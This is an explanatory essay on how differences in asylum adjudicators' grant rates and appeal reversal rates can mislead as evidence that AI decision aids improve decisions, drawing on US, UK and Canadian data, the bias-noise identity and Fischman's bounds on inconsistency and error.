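# Differences between adjudicators and reversals on appeal as tests of AI decision aids

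## What is being measured, and what could an AI aid change?

Asylum is the protection a state gives to people who would face persecution in their own country. Claims are decided by an adjudicator, who may be an asylum officer, a caseworker, a tribunal member or a judge, and who often has little to go on beyond the claimant's account and general information about the country. Adjudicators reach different results on similar claims often enough that researchers study the differences. Some governments now give adjudicators AI aids that summarise the file, look up policy or suggest an outcome, but the adjudicator still makes the decision.

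Suppose an agency introduces an AI aid and two figures then improve. Adjudicators' grant rates (the share of cases each one decides in the claimant's favour) move closer together, so the outcome depends less on who receives the file. The reversal rate also falls. Here, that rate is the share of appealed decisions, excluding withdrawn appeals, that the reviewing body overturns or sends back for a fresh decision. Adjudicators may be making fewer mistakes, but both figures would also improve if the aid had led everyone, including the judges who hear the appeals, to make the same mistakes.

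### From first decision to appeal

In the United States, a person who is not facing deportation applies for asylum to U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). USCIS's *Affirmative Asylum Referrals Without Interview* (2026) sets out the asylum officer's three options. The officer grants asylum to an applicant who qualifies and merits it. If an applicant does not qualify, the officer denies the claim when the applicant has another lawful basis to stay, and otherwise refers the case to an immigration judge. A referral is not a denial, as the refugee organisation HIAS points out, but it places the person in removal proceedings, where the judge considers the claim in an adversarial hearing. People already in removal proceedings apply directly to the judge.

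Officers used to offer every applicant an interview. Since 28 July 2026 they may refer a case without an interview, based only on the papers, and USCIS estimates that the change could affect up to 444,724 of the 1,434,145 applications in its backlog. The agency concedes that officers may refer some applications they could have granted, but expects this to be rare. An officer's grant rates from before and after that date therefore do not measure quite the same thing.

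Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the Board of Immigration Appeals, a body inside the Justice Department. One Board member normally decides the appeal unless the case calls for a panel of three, and that member may uphold the judge without writing an opinion if the result was correct and any errors were harmless (Sury, 2026, *New BIA Procedural Rules*). A claimant who loses can then petition a federal court of appeals.

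From 17 December 2026, under a final rule, the Board will dismiss an appeal by default unless a majority of its permanent members votes within ten days to hear it, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). A federal judge struck down an earlier version of the default, mainly because the department had skipped the required public consultation. If these dismissals count as failed appeals in the statistics, the Board's reversal rate will very likely fall, regardless of any change in the quality of the decisions being appealed.

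In the United Kingdom, a Home Office caseworker makes the first decision. A claimant can appeal a refusal to the Immigration and Asylum Chamber of the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge decides questions of both fact and law. A further appeal to the Upper Tribunal requires permission and covers only points of law. The chamber had 139,000 open cases of all types at the end of 2025, according to the Home Office's *The new Independent Appeals Body* (2026). The government wants to replace the chamber with this new body. Bell (2026) explains in *The Immigration and Asylum Bill (Part 1)* that "executive adjudicators", who need no background in law, would hear most of the new body's cases. Reversal rates from before and after such a reform would compare caseworkers' decisions with those of two different kinds of reviewer.

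In Canada, a tribunal makes the first decision. An officer checks only whether the claim is eligible for a hearing. A member of the Refugee Protection Division, part of the independent Immigration and Refugee Board, then hears it. Most claimants who lose can appeal to the Board's Refugee Appeal Division, which can confirm the decision, substitute its own or send the case back. The next step is the Federal Court, which must first agree to take the case.

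### Why random assignment matters

A gap between two adjudicators' grant rates means little if one of them receives stronger claims. Random assignment of cases in the United States removes much of that doubt. *Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007) analysed some 400,000 US decisions and concluded from the disparities that, in many cases, nothing matters more than a clerk's random assignment of the application to an officer or judge. In *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, TRAC, a research organisation that compiles immigration court records, compares the procedure to a drug trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance. Over many cases, each judge receives about the same mix of nationalities, of strong and weak accounts, and of claimants with and without lawyers. A gap too large to be explained by chance therefore comes from the judges.

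Two judges with identical standards can have different grant rates by chance, especially when each has decided few cases. The standard error of a grant rate p over n cases is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. If both judges would grant 40 per cent of claims in the long run, the standard error for 100 cases is 4.9 percentage points. Their observed rates would then be within about 14 points of each other in nineteen comparisons out of twenty. With 1,000 cases each, that range shrinks to about 4 points. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* leaves out judges with fewer than 100 asylum decisions, which removes the largest chance differences but not all of them.

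Grant rates can be fairly compared only between judges who are randomly assigned cases from the same pool. TRAC warns against comparing judges who sit on different courts, because the caseload and the supply of lawyers vary from place to place. A statistical report for the US Commission on International Religious Freedom (USCIRF) similarly notes that, in cases from 2000 to 2003, the applicant's port of entry determined which court received the claim. Where an agency sends certain nationalities to certain adjudicators, as Canada's refugee board has done, raw grant rates also partly reflect the countries on each member's list. Even when assignment is perfectly random, a difference between two judges' grant rates doesn't show which judge is nearer the right answer.

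### Where an AI aid enters the decision

Summary tools condense the evidence. The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool, for example, uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to summarise the transcript of an asylum interview. A transcript can run to fifty pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The caseworker receives the summary after the interview and before the decision, while forming a view of what the claimant said.

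A policy search tool supplies background information that the adjudicator uses to judge that account. The British example, Asylum Policy Search, is a chat assistant that finds and summarises official notes on conditions in the claimant's country. Caseworkers in the Home Office trial used it before the interview and again when writing the decision, so it may affect which questions they ask as well as how they treat the replies. The campaign group Open Rights Group says in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that both tools now play a part in every British asylum decision.

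A score or recommendation comes last and bears directly on the outcome. The software might rate how likely a claim is to succeed, or propose that the adjudicator grant or refuse it. Some American courts already give judges such scores for bail decisions. A recommendation is the most direct of these influences and the easiest to study, since an agency can count how often adjudicators follow it. An agency can't make that count for a summary, which proposes nothing to follow or reject. If the summary omits an arrest that the claimant described on page 31, a caseworker who relies on it has no reason to notice the omission, and the decision letter may still look well reasoned.

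### Bias and noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein supply the usual vocabulary for errors of this kind. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, imagine teams of friends at a shooting range. One team's shots cluster tightly around the bull's-eye. Another team is biased: its shots land systematically off target. A noisy team scatters its shots. In an interview, Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman defines bias as the average of the errors and noise as their variability. The two combine in a simple identity:

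mean squared error = bias² + noise²

To prove this, suppose several adjudicators judge the same claim, and let each one's error be their judgment minus the correct value. The bias, b, is the average error. Each error is b plus a personal deviation d, and the deviations average zero. Squaring b + d gives b² + 2bd + d². The middle term averages zero because the deviations do, so the mean squared error is b² plus the average of d². The average of d² is the variance of the judgments, and noise is its square root, the standard deviation.

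Suppose five adjudicators rate the strength of one claim from 0 to 100 and grant asylum at 50 or above. A correct reading of the evidence would put the claim at 60. The adjudicators first work from the full transcript, and then from a summary that leaves out a piece of evidence damaging to the claimant's government.

| | Five ratings | Average | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
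| Full transcript | 45, 55, 60, 65, 75 | 60 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Faulty summary | 43, 44, 45, 46, 47 | 45 | 225 | 2 | 227 |

Noise has almost disappeared, but total error has more than doubled. Four of the five would have granted the claim from the transcript, and none grants it from the summary. An appeal judge who relied on the same summary might also arrive at 45 and let the refusal stand.

Asylum decisions are yes or no, not ratings, but the identity survives the change. Count a grant as 1 and a refusal as 0, with 1 as the correct answer. From the transcript the average decision is 0.8, so the bias is −0.2 and its square 0.04. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The sum is 0.20, exactly the share of adjudicators who got the claim wrong. From the summary, noise is zero and the error rate is 100 per cent. (The arithmetic weighs a wrongful grant and a wrongful refusal equally. Many people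 would not, since a wrongful refusal can send someone back to persecution.)

Bias has to be measured separately for each claim. If an aid makes all adjudicators underrate one claim by 15 points and overrate another by 15, their average error is zero, although they are all wrong about both claims. An agency could therefore find no overall lean towards refusal and still have many shared errors, which are mistakes that several adjudicators make on the same case more often than chance would produce.

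Noise is also much easier to observe than bias. An agency can have several adjudicators decide the same file and count the disagreements without knowing the right answer. Measuring bias requires knowing the right answer, which is seldom possible in asylum cases because the decisive events happened abroad, often without witnesses. For some claims the law may not require a single result, in which case two adjudicators can disagree without either being in error.

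*How noisy is your company*, a strategy+business article on the three authors' work, separates noise into three kinds. Level noise is variation in people's average responses, as when one judge is harsher overall than another. Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases. One asylum judge may readily believe political dissidents and doubt religious converts, while a colleague does the reverse. If both grant asylum equally often, comparing their overall grant rates will miss this difference. Occasion noise is variation within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days. If the three kinds are independent, the sum of their squares equals the square of total noise.

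A comparison of grant rates mostly captures level noise. An aid could therefore bring grant rates closer together while adjudicators still disagreed about which claimants to believe. It could also reduce occasion noise if caseworkers started from the same summary whether they were tired or rested. However, a language model that words its summary differently on each run would reintroduce some of that variation.

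### Four possible results

Since agreement and accuracy can move separately, an aid can have four results.

Agencies hope for more agreement and fewer errors. For example, a search tool might show caseworkers a recent country note when half of them would have relied on an outdated one. Those who would have wrongly refused the claim would then grant it, as their colleagues do. The five adjudicators with the faulty summary illustrate how agreement and errors can both increase.

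An AI aid can reduce errors while also reducing agreement among adjudicators. Five adjudicators might all wrongly refuse a claim because they share a mistaken belief about the country. If an aid then finds evidence that persuades three of them to grant it, the error rate falls from 100 to 40 per cent. But six of the ten possible pairs of adjudicators now disagree, where none did before, so an agency that tracked only consistency would conclude that the aid had failed. An aid can also reduce both accuracy and agreement, for instance if it gives poor recommendations that only some adjudicators follow.

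Converging grant rates make it more likely that adjudicators agree more, at least in how lenient they are overall, but the faulty summary could explain the convergence as well as the up-to-date country note could. A lower reversal rate helps distinguish between these explanations only if the appeal judge can see something the first adjudicator missed.

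## How much does an asylum outcome depend on who decides it?

Two immigration judges in the same building can differ by more than 80 percentage points in how often they grant asylum to people from the same country. *Refugee Roulette*, by Schoenholtz and colleagues, reports gaps of this size using government records from every level of the American asylum system: about 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers, 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, 126,000 by the Board of Immigration Appeals and 4,215 by the federal courts of appeals. The officers' decisions date from fiscal years 1999 to 2005, and the judges' from January 2000 to August 2004. The Board kept no statistics on how its individual members decided, so the best evidence on individuals concerns officers and judges.

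The study's main comparisons cover only countries that produced many successful claims. The researchers compared adjudicators with colleagues in the same office, then looked at one nationality at a time. The table gives their results for the four largest immigration courts and excludes judges with fewer than 50 cases from the country concerned.

| Court | Applicants | Lowest judge's grant rate | Highest judge's grant rate | Court average |
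|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | Colombian | 5% | 88% | 30% |
| New York | Albanian | 5% | 96% | 67% |
| Los Angeles | Chinese | 9% | 81% | 36% |
| San Francisco | Indian | 3% | 84% | 52% |

The two Los Angeles judges decided 117 and 118 claims by Chinese applicants. With that many cases each, the grant rates of two equally lenient judges would rarely differ by more than about 13 percentage points by chance.

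Asylum officers differed too, although a supervisor reviewed every decision. The study counts an officer as an outlier if their grant rate is more than 50 per cent above or below their office's average. In the Region D office, one of 64 officers was an outlier, compared with 27 of 53 in Region H. Part of this difference arises because a higher average gives a wider range. Region D granted 62 per cent of claims on average, so an officer there could grant anywhere from 31 to 93 per cent without being an outlier, while in Region H the range was only 13 to 39 per cent. But this doesn't explain the difference between Regions A and G. Their averages were similar, at 35 and 38 per cent, yet 6 per cent of officers were outliers in one and 35 per cent in the other.

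Chance also produces some outliers. Region H granted only 15 per cent of Chinese claims, and the study included officers who had decided as few as 25. Even if every officer had applied the same standard, about a quarter of those with exactly 25 cases would have been outliers by chance. The actual share was 60 per cent, and one officer refused all 273 Chinese applicants, which chance cannot explain.

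Region C shows how an overall grant rate can hide disagreement. Only one officer in eleven was an outlier across all the countries studied, and only three of 42 were outliers on Chinese claims. But on Indian claims, grant rates among officers in the same office ranged from 3 to 88 per cent. Estimating how often two adjudicators would disagree about the same case requires further assumptions, such as those Joshua Fischman made for New York.

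### Later figures from the United States and Canada

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, used regression to adjust for recorded differences between cases, such as nationality, legal representation and whether the person applied within a year of arrival. GAO's *U.S. Asylum System* (2008) covers more than 198,000 decisions at 19 courts. In 14 of those courts, applicants who had first applied to an asylum officer were at least four times as likely to win before the most generous judge as before the strictest.

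GAO's *Asylum* (2016) estimates how much the chances of a hypothetical applicant with average characteristics depended on the judge. Between May 2007 and September 2014, such an applicant would have had a 13 per cent chance of asylum with one judge and a 60 per cent chance with another. For someone who first claimed asylum in removal proceedings, the figures were 11 and 68 per cent. Each pair marks the ends of the middle 95 per cent of estimated rates, so the gap isn't due to a single outlying judge. But GAO had no data on the merits of individual claims, so its adjustments can't fully replace random assignment.

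Some judges told GAO that the law itself allows different results. For example, a judge may accept an applicant's credible testimony alone or require evidence to corroborate it.

Large gaps between judges in the same city persisted. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024), which covers fiscal years 2019 to 2024, found that one San Francisco judge denied 1.3 per cent of asylum claims and another denied 91.6 per cent. In New York, denial rates ranged from 3.2 to 92.6 per cent. Houston's judges had much closer rates, but only because all 23 denied at least 70.9 per cent of claims. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) again found a range of more than 90 percentage points in San Francisco.

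Canada has similar gaps, which the law professor Sean Rehaag described to a parliamentary committee in testimony available on openparliament.ca. In 2017, one member of the Refugee Protection Division granted 19 per cent of claims and another granted 97 per cent. Canada does not assign all cases at random, but Rehaag said that large differences remained after he accounted for country of origin and other factors. Members of the appeal division allowed between 8.2 and 61 per cent of appeals. An earlier member refused all 174 claims he heard from 2008 to 2010, when the average grant rate was 50 per cent. He explicitly said that he believed the claimant in only one of those cases, which he heard with two colleagues.

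### An estimate that overstates the judge's influence

A much larger study appears to show that the merits of a claim matter less than politics and the choice of judge. In *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*, Raman, Vera and Manna (2022) analysed 5,975,440 immigration court proceedings and reported that two scores explain 58.54 per cent of the variation in decisions. Both scores compare a decision with others made in the same court and five-year period for applicants of the same nationality. The consistency score is the share of those cases in which other judges reached the same result. The partisanship score is the share that had the opposite result under a different political climate, defined by the president's party and the state's vote in the last presidential election.

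The researchers calculated both scores from the same decisions that they then used the scores to predict, a problem they acknowledge. This can severely distort the results. Suppose politics and the choice of judge make no difference in a court, and every judge grants the strongest 10 per cent of claims. A grant would differ from 90 per cent of similar cases decided under another government, and a refusal from 10 per cent. A partisanship score of 0.9 would therefore always mean a grant, and 0.1 a refusal, so the score would predict every decision even though partisanship had no effect.

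Judges with high consistency scores tend to be those who grant few claims, because most decisions are refusals and a judge who refuses will usually match the majority. The average score of 0.79 is also close to what chance would produce. If 12.9 per cent of claims succeed, as in this dataset, two decisions picked at random will match about 78 per cent of the time. The 58.54 per cent is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much an outcome depends on the judge and the political climate.

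### How to calculate a disparity

A judge's denial rate can change sharply with the mix of cases, so disparities between judges should be calculated within a single court. TRAC found one judge who denied just under 14 per cent of claims in San Francisco and nearly 95 per cent after moving to Cleveland. The judge may have become stricter, but a different mix of cases could account for much of the change. Specialised dockets cause the same problem within a single court, since a judge who hears mainly detained applicants does not receive the same cases as other judges there.

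A judge's asylum grant rate also depends on when the judge decided cases. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) pools each judge's decisions from fiscal year 2021 to June 2026. Long-serving judges made some of those decisions when more than half of claims nationally succeeded, while a judge appointed in 2026 has worked only since the national rate fell far below that. Their pooled rates would differ even if they now decided every case alike.

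A minimum caseload, such as TRAC's 100 decisions, excludes new judges as well as unreliable rates. TRAC's 2026 report on individual judges omits 217 recent appointees, or 29 per cent of the judges deciding asylum cases that year. An agency studying how an AI aid affected new judges would need to include them and allow for the extra uncertainty in their rates.

Comparisons of judges' grant rates should include withdrawn and abandoned claims. Suppose two judges each receive 100 claims and grant 40. The first refuses the other 60. The second refuses 40, because 20 claimants withdraw before the decision. If the agency counts only grants and refusals, the judges' grant rates are 40 and 50 per cent, although they granted asylum to equal shares of the people assigned to them. Random assignment balances the judges' full caseloads, and dropping some cases afterwards can undo that balance. For the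 same reason, drug trials count patients who stop taking the drug.

Studies differ on whether to count claims that ended without a grant or refusal. Schoenholtz and colleagues excluded 129,328 such claims, and GAO also excluded such claims in 2008. In 2016, GAO instead divided grants by all completed applications. That method has a drawback too, because the government chooses to end some cases. Among claims first made in removal proceedings, the number closed without a decision for reasons other than withdrawal or abandonment rose from 828 in 2009 to 3,960 in 2014, largely because government lawyers dropped low-priority cases. An agency should therefore publish both rates. If an aid's low scores led lawyers to withdraw claims, only the rate based on all completed applications would reflect the lost chances of asylum.

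The last step is to subtract the variation that chance produces, which is the square of the standard error, or p(1 − p)/n. Since chance errors don't depend on which judges are lenient, the variances add:

observed variance = true variance + average of p(1 − p)/n

For 100 decisions at a 40 per cent grant rate, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, so the last term is 24 in squared points. If the observed standard deviation among judges is 15 points, the true variance is 225 − 24 = 201 and the true standard deviation is 14.2 points, so chance adds little to the observed spread. If the observed standard deviation is 6 points, the true variance is 36 − 24 = 12 and the true standard deviation is only 3.5 points. The correction therefore matters most once judges' grant rates have moved close together, which is the result an agency might want to credit to an AI aid.

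An aid could reduce the uncorrected figure just by speeding up the work. If the true standard deviation stays at 5 points while each judge goes from 50 decisions a year to 100, the observed standard deviation will fall from about 8.5 points to 7, although no judge has become more or less lenient.

TRAC reports the gap between the highest and lowest grant rates among a court's judges, but that gap also depends on how many judges the court has. If every judge had a true grant rate of 40 per cent and decided 100 cases, chance alone would produce an expected gap of about 11 points among five judges and 22 among fifty. The standard deviation of the judges' grant rates does not grow with the size of the court in this way, and one unusual judge affects it less.

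### Changes that have nothing to do with AI

Disparities have risen and fallen for decades. For applicants who first went to an asylum officer, GAO's estimated range between judges grew from 29 percentage points in the mid-1990s to 47 points between 2007 and 2014. For people who first claimed asylum in removal proceedings, it grew from 22 points to 57.

Management reforms may have reduced the disparity between judges for a while. After TRAC published its first report in 2006, the Attorney General ordered a review, and the immigration courts introduced more training, mentoring and supervision. TRAC found less disparity in 2008 to 2010, but over the next six years it rose by an average of 27 per cent across 16 courts. In Boston, the gap between the strictest and most lenient judges grew from 11.5 percentage points to 37.5. TRAC suspects that pressure to clear the backlog contributed, but could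 not establish this. If the courts had introduced an ineffective AI aid during these years, it could have appeared to reduce or increase disparity, depending on the timing.

The changes in 2025 and 2026 are larger. Nationally, judges granted 38.2 per cent of asylum claims in August 2024 and 19.2 per cent in August 2025, according to TRAC. By June 2026 the rate was 5.5 per cent. The decline began under President Biden, and TRAC's data to August 2025 show no clear change in the trend when President Trump took office.

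Many of the judges are new. TRAC found that the government fired 279 judges or accepted their resignations in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, equal to about 38 per cent of the 735 serving at the end of the Biden administration's last full fiscal year. Of the judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal 2026, 43 per cent had served before Trump took office. EOIR (2026), the Justice Department office that runs the immigration courts, announced that it had hired more than 300 permanent judges in fiscal 2026, a record.

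Turnover among judges can narrow a disparity even if no judge starts deciding differently. Suppose a court's four judges grant 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of claims. The two most generous leave, and their replacements grant 20 and 30 per cent. The gap between the highest and lowest rates drops from 60 points to 20. If the court had introduced an AI aid in the same month, the whole drop would look like the aid's effect in a before-and-after comparison.

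Following the same judges over time removes the effect of turnover, but their denial rates also changed. TRAC followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points.

New instructions and precedents can change many judges' decisions at once. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that an April 2025 memo encouraged immigration judges to order some asylum seekers removed at an early stage. The Board's precedents bind every immigration court unless the Attorney General or a federal court changes them. If the Board rules that a type of claim no longer qualifies, lenient judges must start refusing claims that their strict colleagues already refused. The two groups' grant rates will then converge, even if the Board misread the law.

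The collapse in the national grant rate by itself narrows the percentage-point gap between judges. If two judges granted 60 and 20 per cent of claims in 2024, and both rates then fell in the same proportion as the national rate, they would now be about 9 and 3 per cent. The gap would have shrunk from 40 points to 6, but a claimant would still be three times as likely to win before the first judge. The *Refugee Roulette* benchmark would show no change, since each judge would still be 50 per cent away from their joint average. An agency could therefore report a large improvement or none, depending on the measure it chose.

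A better test would compare judges who have the aid with judges who don't, in the same court and the same months. If the court chose at random which judges got the aid, new precedents and policies would reach both groups. The test would still need many judges. With ten in each group and a true standard deviation of 15 points in both, the two observed standard deviations would often differ by about 5 points by chance.

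## What does a gap in grant rates show about inconsistency and error?

Suppose two judges at the same court each grant half of the asylum claims they decide. If both had decided every claim, they might have agreed on all of them, on none of them, or, if each decided at random, on about half. Better data on their grant rates would not show which is true, because only one judge decides each claim and nobody sees how the other would have decided it.

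Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, showed that grant rates can still rule out some values of inconsistency, error and indeterminacy, though they can't determine the exact value of any of them. He defines inconsistency as the probability that two randomly chosen judges would decide a randomly chosen case differently. Error is the share of cases in which the decision conflicts with the result the law requires, and indeterminacy is the share in which the law requires no single result. In asylum cases, these terms have to cover findings of fact as well as readings of the law, since many claims depend on whether the judge believes the claimant.

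### The bounds for two judges

Let the first judge grant a share p of claims and the second a share q. If both could decide every claim, the results would fall into four groups:

| | Second judge grants | Second judge refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge grants | a | b | p |
| First judge refuses | c | d | 1 − p |
| Total | q | 1 − q | 1 |

The gap in grant rates, p − q, equals b − c, while inconsistency equals b + c. When an agency compares grant rates, claims that only the first judge would grant therefore cancel against claims that only the second would grant, even though the judges disagree on all of them.

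Since b is p − a and c is q − a, inconsistency is p + q − 2a, and everything depends on a, the share of claims that both would grant. That share can't exceed the smaller of p and q, which makes |p − q| the lowest possible inconsistency. Nor can it fall below zero, or below p + q − 1 if the two rates add up to more than 1. Hence:

|p − q| ≤ inconsistency ≤ the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q

For judges who grant 30 and 40 per cent of claims, inconsistency lies between 10 and 70 per cent. It is 10 per cent if the more generous judge would grant everything the stricter one would, plus another ten claims in a hundred. Fischman calls such judges monotonic: they rank claims in the same order and differ only in where they draw the line. It is 70 per cent if there is no claim that both would grant. (When the two rates add up to more than 100 per cent, some overlap is unavoidable, and judges reach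 the upper bound if there is no claim that both would refuse.)

When all of a court's judges hear the same cases, we can measure how often any two of them disagree. In the US Supreme Court's 2000 to 2009 terms, Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29 per cent of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62 per cent. Given only those rates, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33 to 91 per cent of cases. They disagreed in 41 per cent. Ginsburg took the liberal side and Thomas did not in 37 per cent of cases, and the reverse happened in 4 per cent. The gap between their rates is the difference between those two figures, 33 percentage points, and the inconsistency is their sum, 41 per cent.

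That pair was close to the lower bound, but asylum judges needn't be. A judge who readily believes dissidents and doubts converts ranks claims differently from a colleague with the opposite leanings. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, estimates that Canadian refugee appeal judges with equal approval rates still disagree on 13 per cent of claimants, although the lower bound for such judges is zero.

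Sorting claims by type can narrow the bounds on inconsistency. Suppose half of a court's claimants are dissidents and half are converts. One judge grants 80 per cent of the dissidents' claims and 20 per cent of the converts', and a colleague does the reverse. Both grant 50 per cent overall, which is compatible with any inconsistency from 0 to 100 per cent. But within each group their rates differ by 60 points, so they must disagree in at least 60 per cent of cases. An agency that records only nationality and outcome would miss this, because dissidents and converts often come from the same country.

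### A court of seven judges

Fischman's main illustration is an imaginary court whose seven judges grant 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50 and 60 per cent of claims. The gaps between their grant rates add up to 440 percentage points across the 21 possible pairs of judges, an average of about 21 points per pair. Two judges picked at random would therefore disagree in at least about 21 per cent of cases. They would disagree no more often than that if all seven ranked the claims in the same order.

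The upper bound is harder to find, because three judges can't all disagree with one another on the same claim. Disagreement is greatest when the grants are spread as evenly as possible over the claims. The seven rates add up to 230 per cent, so an average claim would win before 2.3 of the seven judges. In the most even spread, 70 per cent of claims would win before two judges and 30 per cent before three. A claim that two judges would grant and five would refuse splits 2 × 5 = 10 of the 21 pairs of judges. A claim that three would grant splits 3 × 4 = 12. The average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6 pairs, or 50.5 per cent.

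Such an even spread means that the judges collectively see no claim as noticeably stronger than another, which seems far-fetched, though less so where clear cases never reach a judge. Katz and Sandroni (2025), in *The Judging Game*, argue that when clear cases settle out of court, the decisions of rational and competent judges can look just like coin tosses. Asylum claims don't settle, but American asylum officers grant some of the strong ones before an immigration judge sees them. The weak ones stay in the judges' caseload, so the true figure is probably well below the upper bound.

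Grant rates also imply a minimum error rate if every claim has one right answer. Suppose that 30 per cent of claims deserve asylum. The judge who grants 10 per cent must then be wrong in at least 20 per cent of cases, and the judge who grants 60 per cent must be wrong in at least 30 per cent. The seven judges' grant rates differ from 30 per cent by 20, 10, 5, 0, 5, 20 and 30 points, an average of 12.9. Assuming any other share of deserving claims gives a higher average, because the sum of distances to a set of numbers is smallest at their median, which here is 30. So at least 12.9 per cent of this court's decisions are wrong, whatever the law requires. The true figure could be much higher, since a judge who grants the right number of claims may still grant the wrong ones.

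### The trade-off between indeterminacy and error

Fischman's method also works without the assumption that every claim has one right answer, which anyone who thinks asylum law often leaves the result open will reject. Let r be the share of claims that the law requires judges to grant, and u the share it leaves open. A judge could then grant any share from r to r + u without making a mistake. A judge who grants a share p is wrong in at least r − p of cases if p is below r, and in at least p − r − u of cases if p is above r + u.

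Say the law leaves 20 per cent of claims open and requires a grant in another 20 per cent. Faultless judges could have grant rates anywhere from 20 to 40 per cent. In the court of seven, the strictest judge falls 10 points below that range, and the two most generous exceed it by 10 and 20. Those 40 points, divided among seven judges, give a minimum error of 5.7 per cent, and no other value of r gives less. Repeating the calculation for other values of u produces what Fischman calls the indeterminacy-error curve:

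| Share of claims with no single right answer | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0% |

If none of the seven judges ever makes a mistake, the law must leave at least half of the claims open, because the strictest and the most generous judge would disagree about at least half. The grant rates can't show which row of the table is true, but given those rates, an official can't consistently claim both that the law is clear and that the judges follow it.

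Fischman applied the method to New York's immigration court, using 2,593 claims by Chinese applicants in 2003. He left out people who first sought asylum in removal proceedings, since many were in detention and the court may not have assigned their cases at random. He counted abandoned and withdrawn claims as losses, because applicants were more likely to give up when they were assigned a strict judge.

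Among judges with at least 50 of these cases, grant rates were spread fairly evenly from 2 to 89 per cent. Average inconsistency was at least 28.8 and at most 51.7 per cent. The lower figure is roughly what an even spread would give, since the average gap between two rates spread evenly over a range is a third of that range, and a third of 87 is 29. The upper figure is close to what coin tosses would produce.

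If each New York claim had one right answer, the judges decided at least 20 per cent of them wrongly. If 20 per cent of the claims were indeterminate, the minimum error rate falls to 10 per cent. For the judges to have made no errors, at least 84 per cent of the claims would have to be indeterminate. Few lawyers would say that asylum law leaves so many claims open, so the court very likely made many mistakes. The grant rates don't show whether the strict judges or the generous ones made more of them.

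### What changes when an AI aid brings the judges together

Suppose all seven judges in the imaginary court get an AI aid, and each ends up with a grant rate equal to their joint average, 230 ÷ 7 = 32.9 per cent.

| | Before the aid | After the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Grant rates | 10% to 60% | 32.9% for every judge |
| Minimum inconsistency | 21% | 0% |
| Maximum inconsistency | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Minimum error, if every claim has one right answer | 12.9% | 0% |
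| Maximum error, on the same assumption | 87.1% | 100% |

The minimum inconsistency falls to zero because all seven judges now have the same grant rate. The maximum inconsistency doesn't change, because it depends only on the total of the seven rates, which is still 230 per cent. The minimum error also falls to zero, because the law might require judges to grant exactly 32.9 per cent of claims, and all seven might be granting the right ones.

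The last row may be surprising. The maximum error rate is always 100 per cent minus the minimum, because switching every right answer from grant to refusal or the reverse would turn an error rate of 12.9 per cent into 87.1 per cent. When the judges' grant rates differ, some decisions must be right and some must be wrong. When the rates are equal, all seven judges could be right in every case or wrong in every case, so convergence has widened the range of possible error in both directions.

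Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 claims deserve asylum. Before the aid is introduced, the seven judges all rank the claims correctly but grant different shares of them, so their average error rate is the minimum, 12.9 per cent. The aid then supplies outdated country notes, and all the judges start refusing people from a country that has become dangerous and granting claims from one that has become safe. Each judge now grants the same 329 claims, of which 180 are deserving and 149 are not, and wrongly refuses the other 120 deserving claims. Disparity and inconsistency have disappeared, but each judge makes 269 mistakes in 1,000 cases, more than double the earlier average.

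Fischman mostly sets aside the maximum for error, because error would reach it only if a majority of judges were wrong in every case with a right answer. He suggests this might happen where the law is out of date or the legal system is dysfunctional. As a possible remedy, he also considers assuming that judges are right when almost all of them would decide a case the same way. Some legal philosophers defend this assumption by arguing that the law is whatever the legal community takes it to be. The assumption is reasonable for a disputed phrase in a statute, but much weaker for a question of fact, such as whether the police arrested the claimant, and weaker still if all the judges learned about the arrest from the same summary.

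Inconsistency might also have risen. If the seven judges now grant the same number of claims but pick them independently, any two of them will disagree with probability 2 × 0.329 × 0.671, or 44 per cent, whereas they might have started at 21 per cent. An aid could have this effect if it told each judge the court's average grant rate, because a strict judge could reach the average by granting claims that colleagues would refuse.

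Fischman warns that the ranges estimated before and after a reform will typically overlap, which makes it impossible to tell whether inconsistency rose or fell. Here the range is 21 to 50.5 per cent before the aid and 0 to 50.5 per cent after it. An agency could prove from grant rates alone that the aid had reduced inconsistency only if the new maximum were below the old minimum. In this court, the average grant rate would have to fall below about 10.5 per cent or rise above about 89.5 per cent, so that almost every claimant got the same answer.

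The American courts have recently come close to that situation. If all seven judges granted 5.5 per cent of claims, the national rate in June 2026, their inconsistency could not exceed 11 per cent. The agency could truthfully report that its judges had become more consistent. But if 30 per cent of claims still deserved asylum, every judge would wrongly refuse at least 24.5 per cent of all claimants, well above the 12.9 per cent error rate the court might have had before.

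Even if the aid made all seven judges' true grant rates equal at 32.9 per cent, their observed rates would still differ by chance. With 100 cases per judge, the estimated minimum inconsistency would be about 5 per cent unless the agency corrected for chance, as Fischman does.

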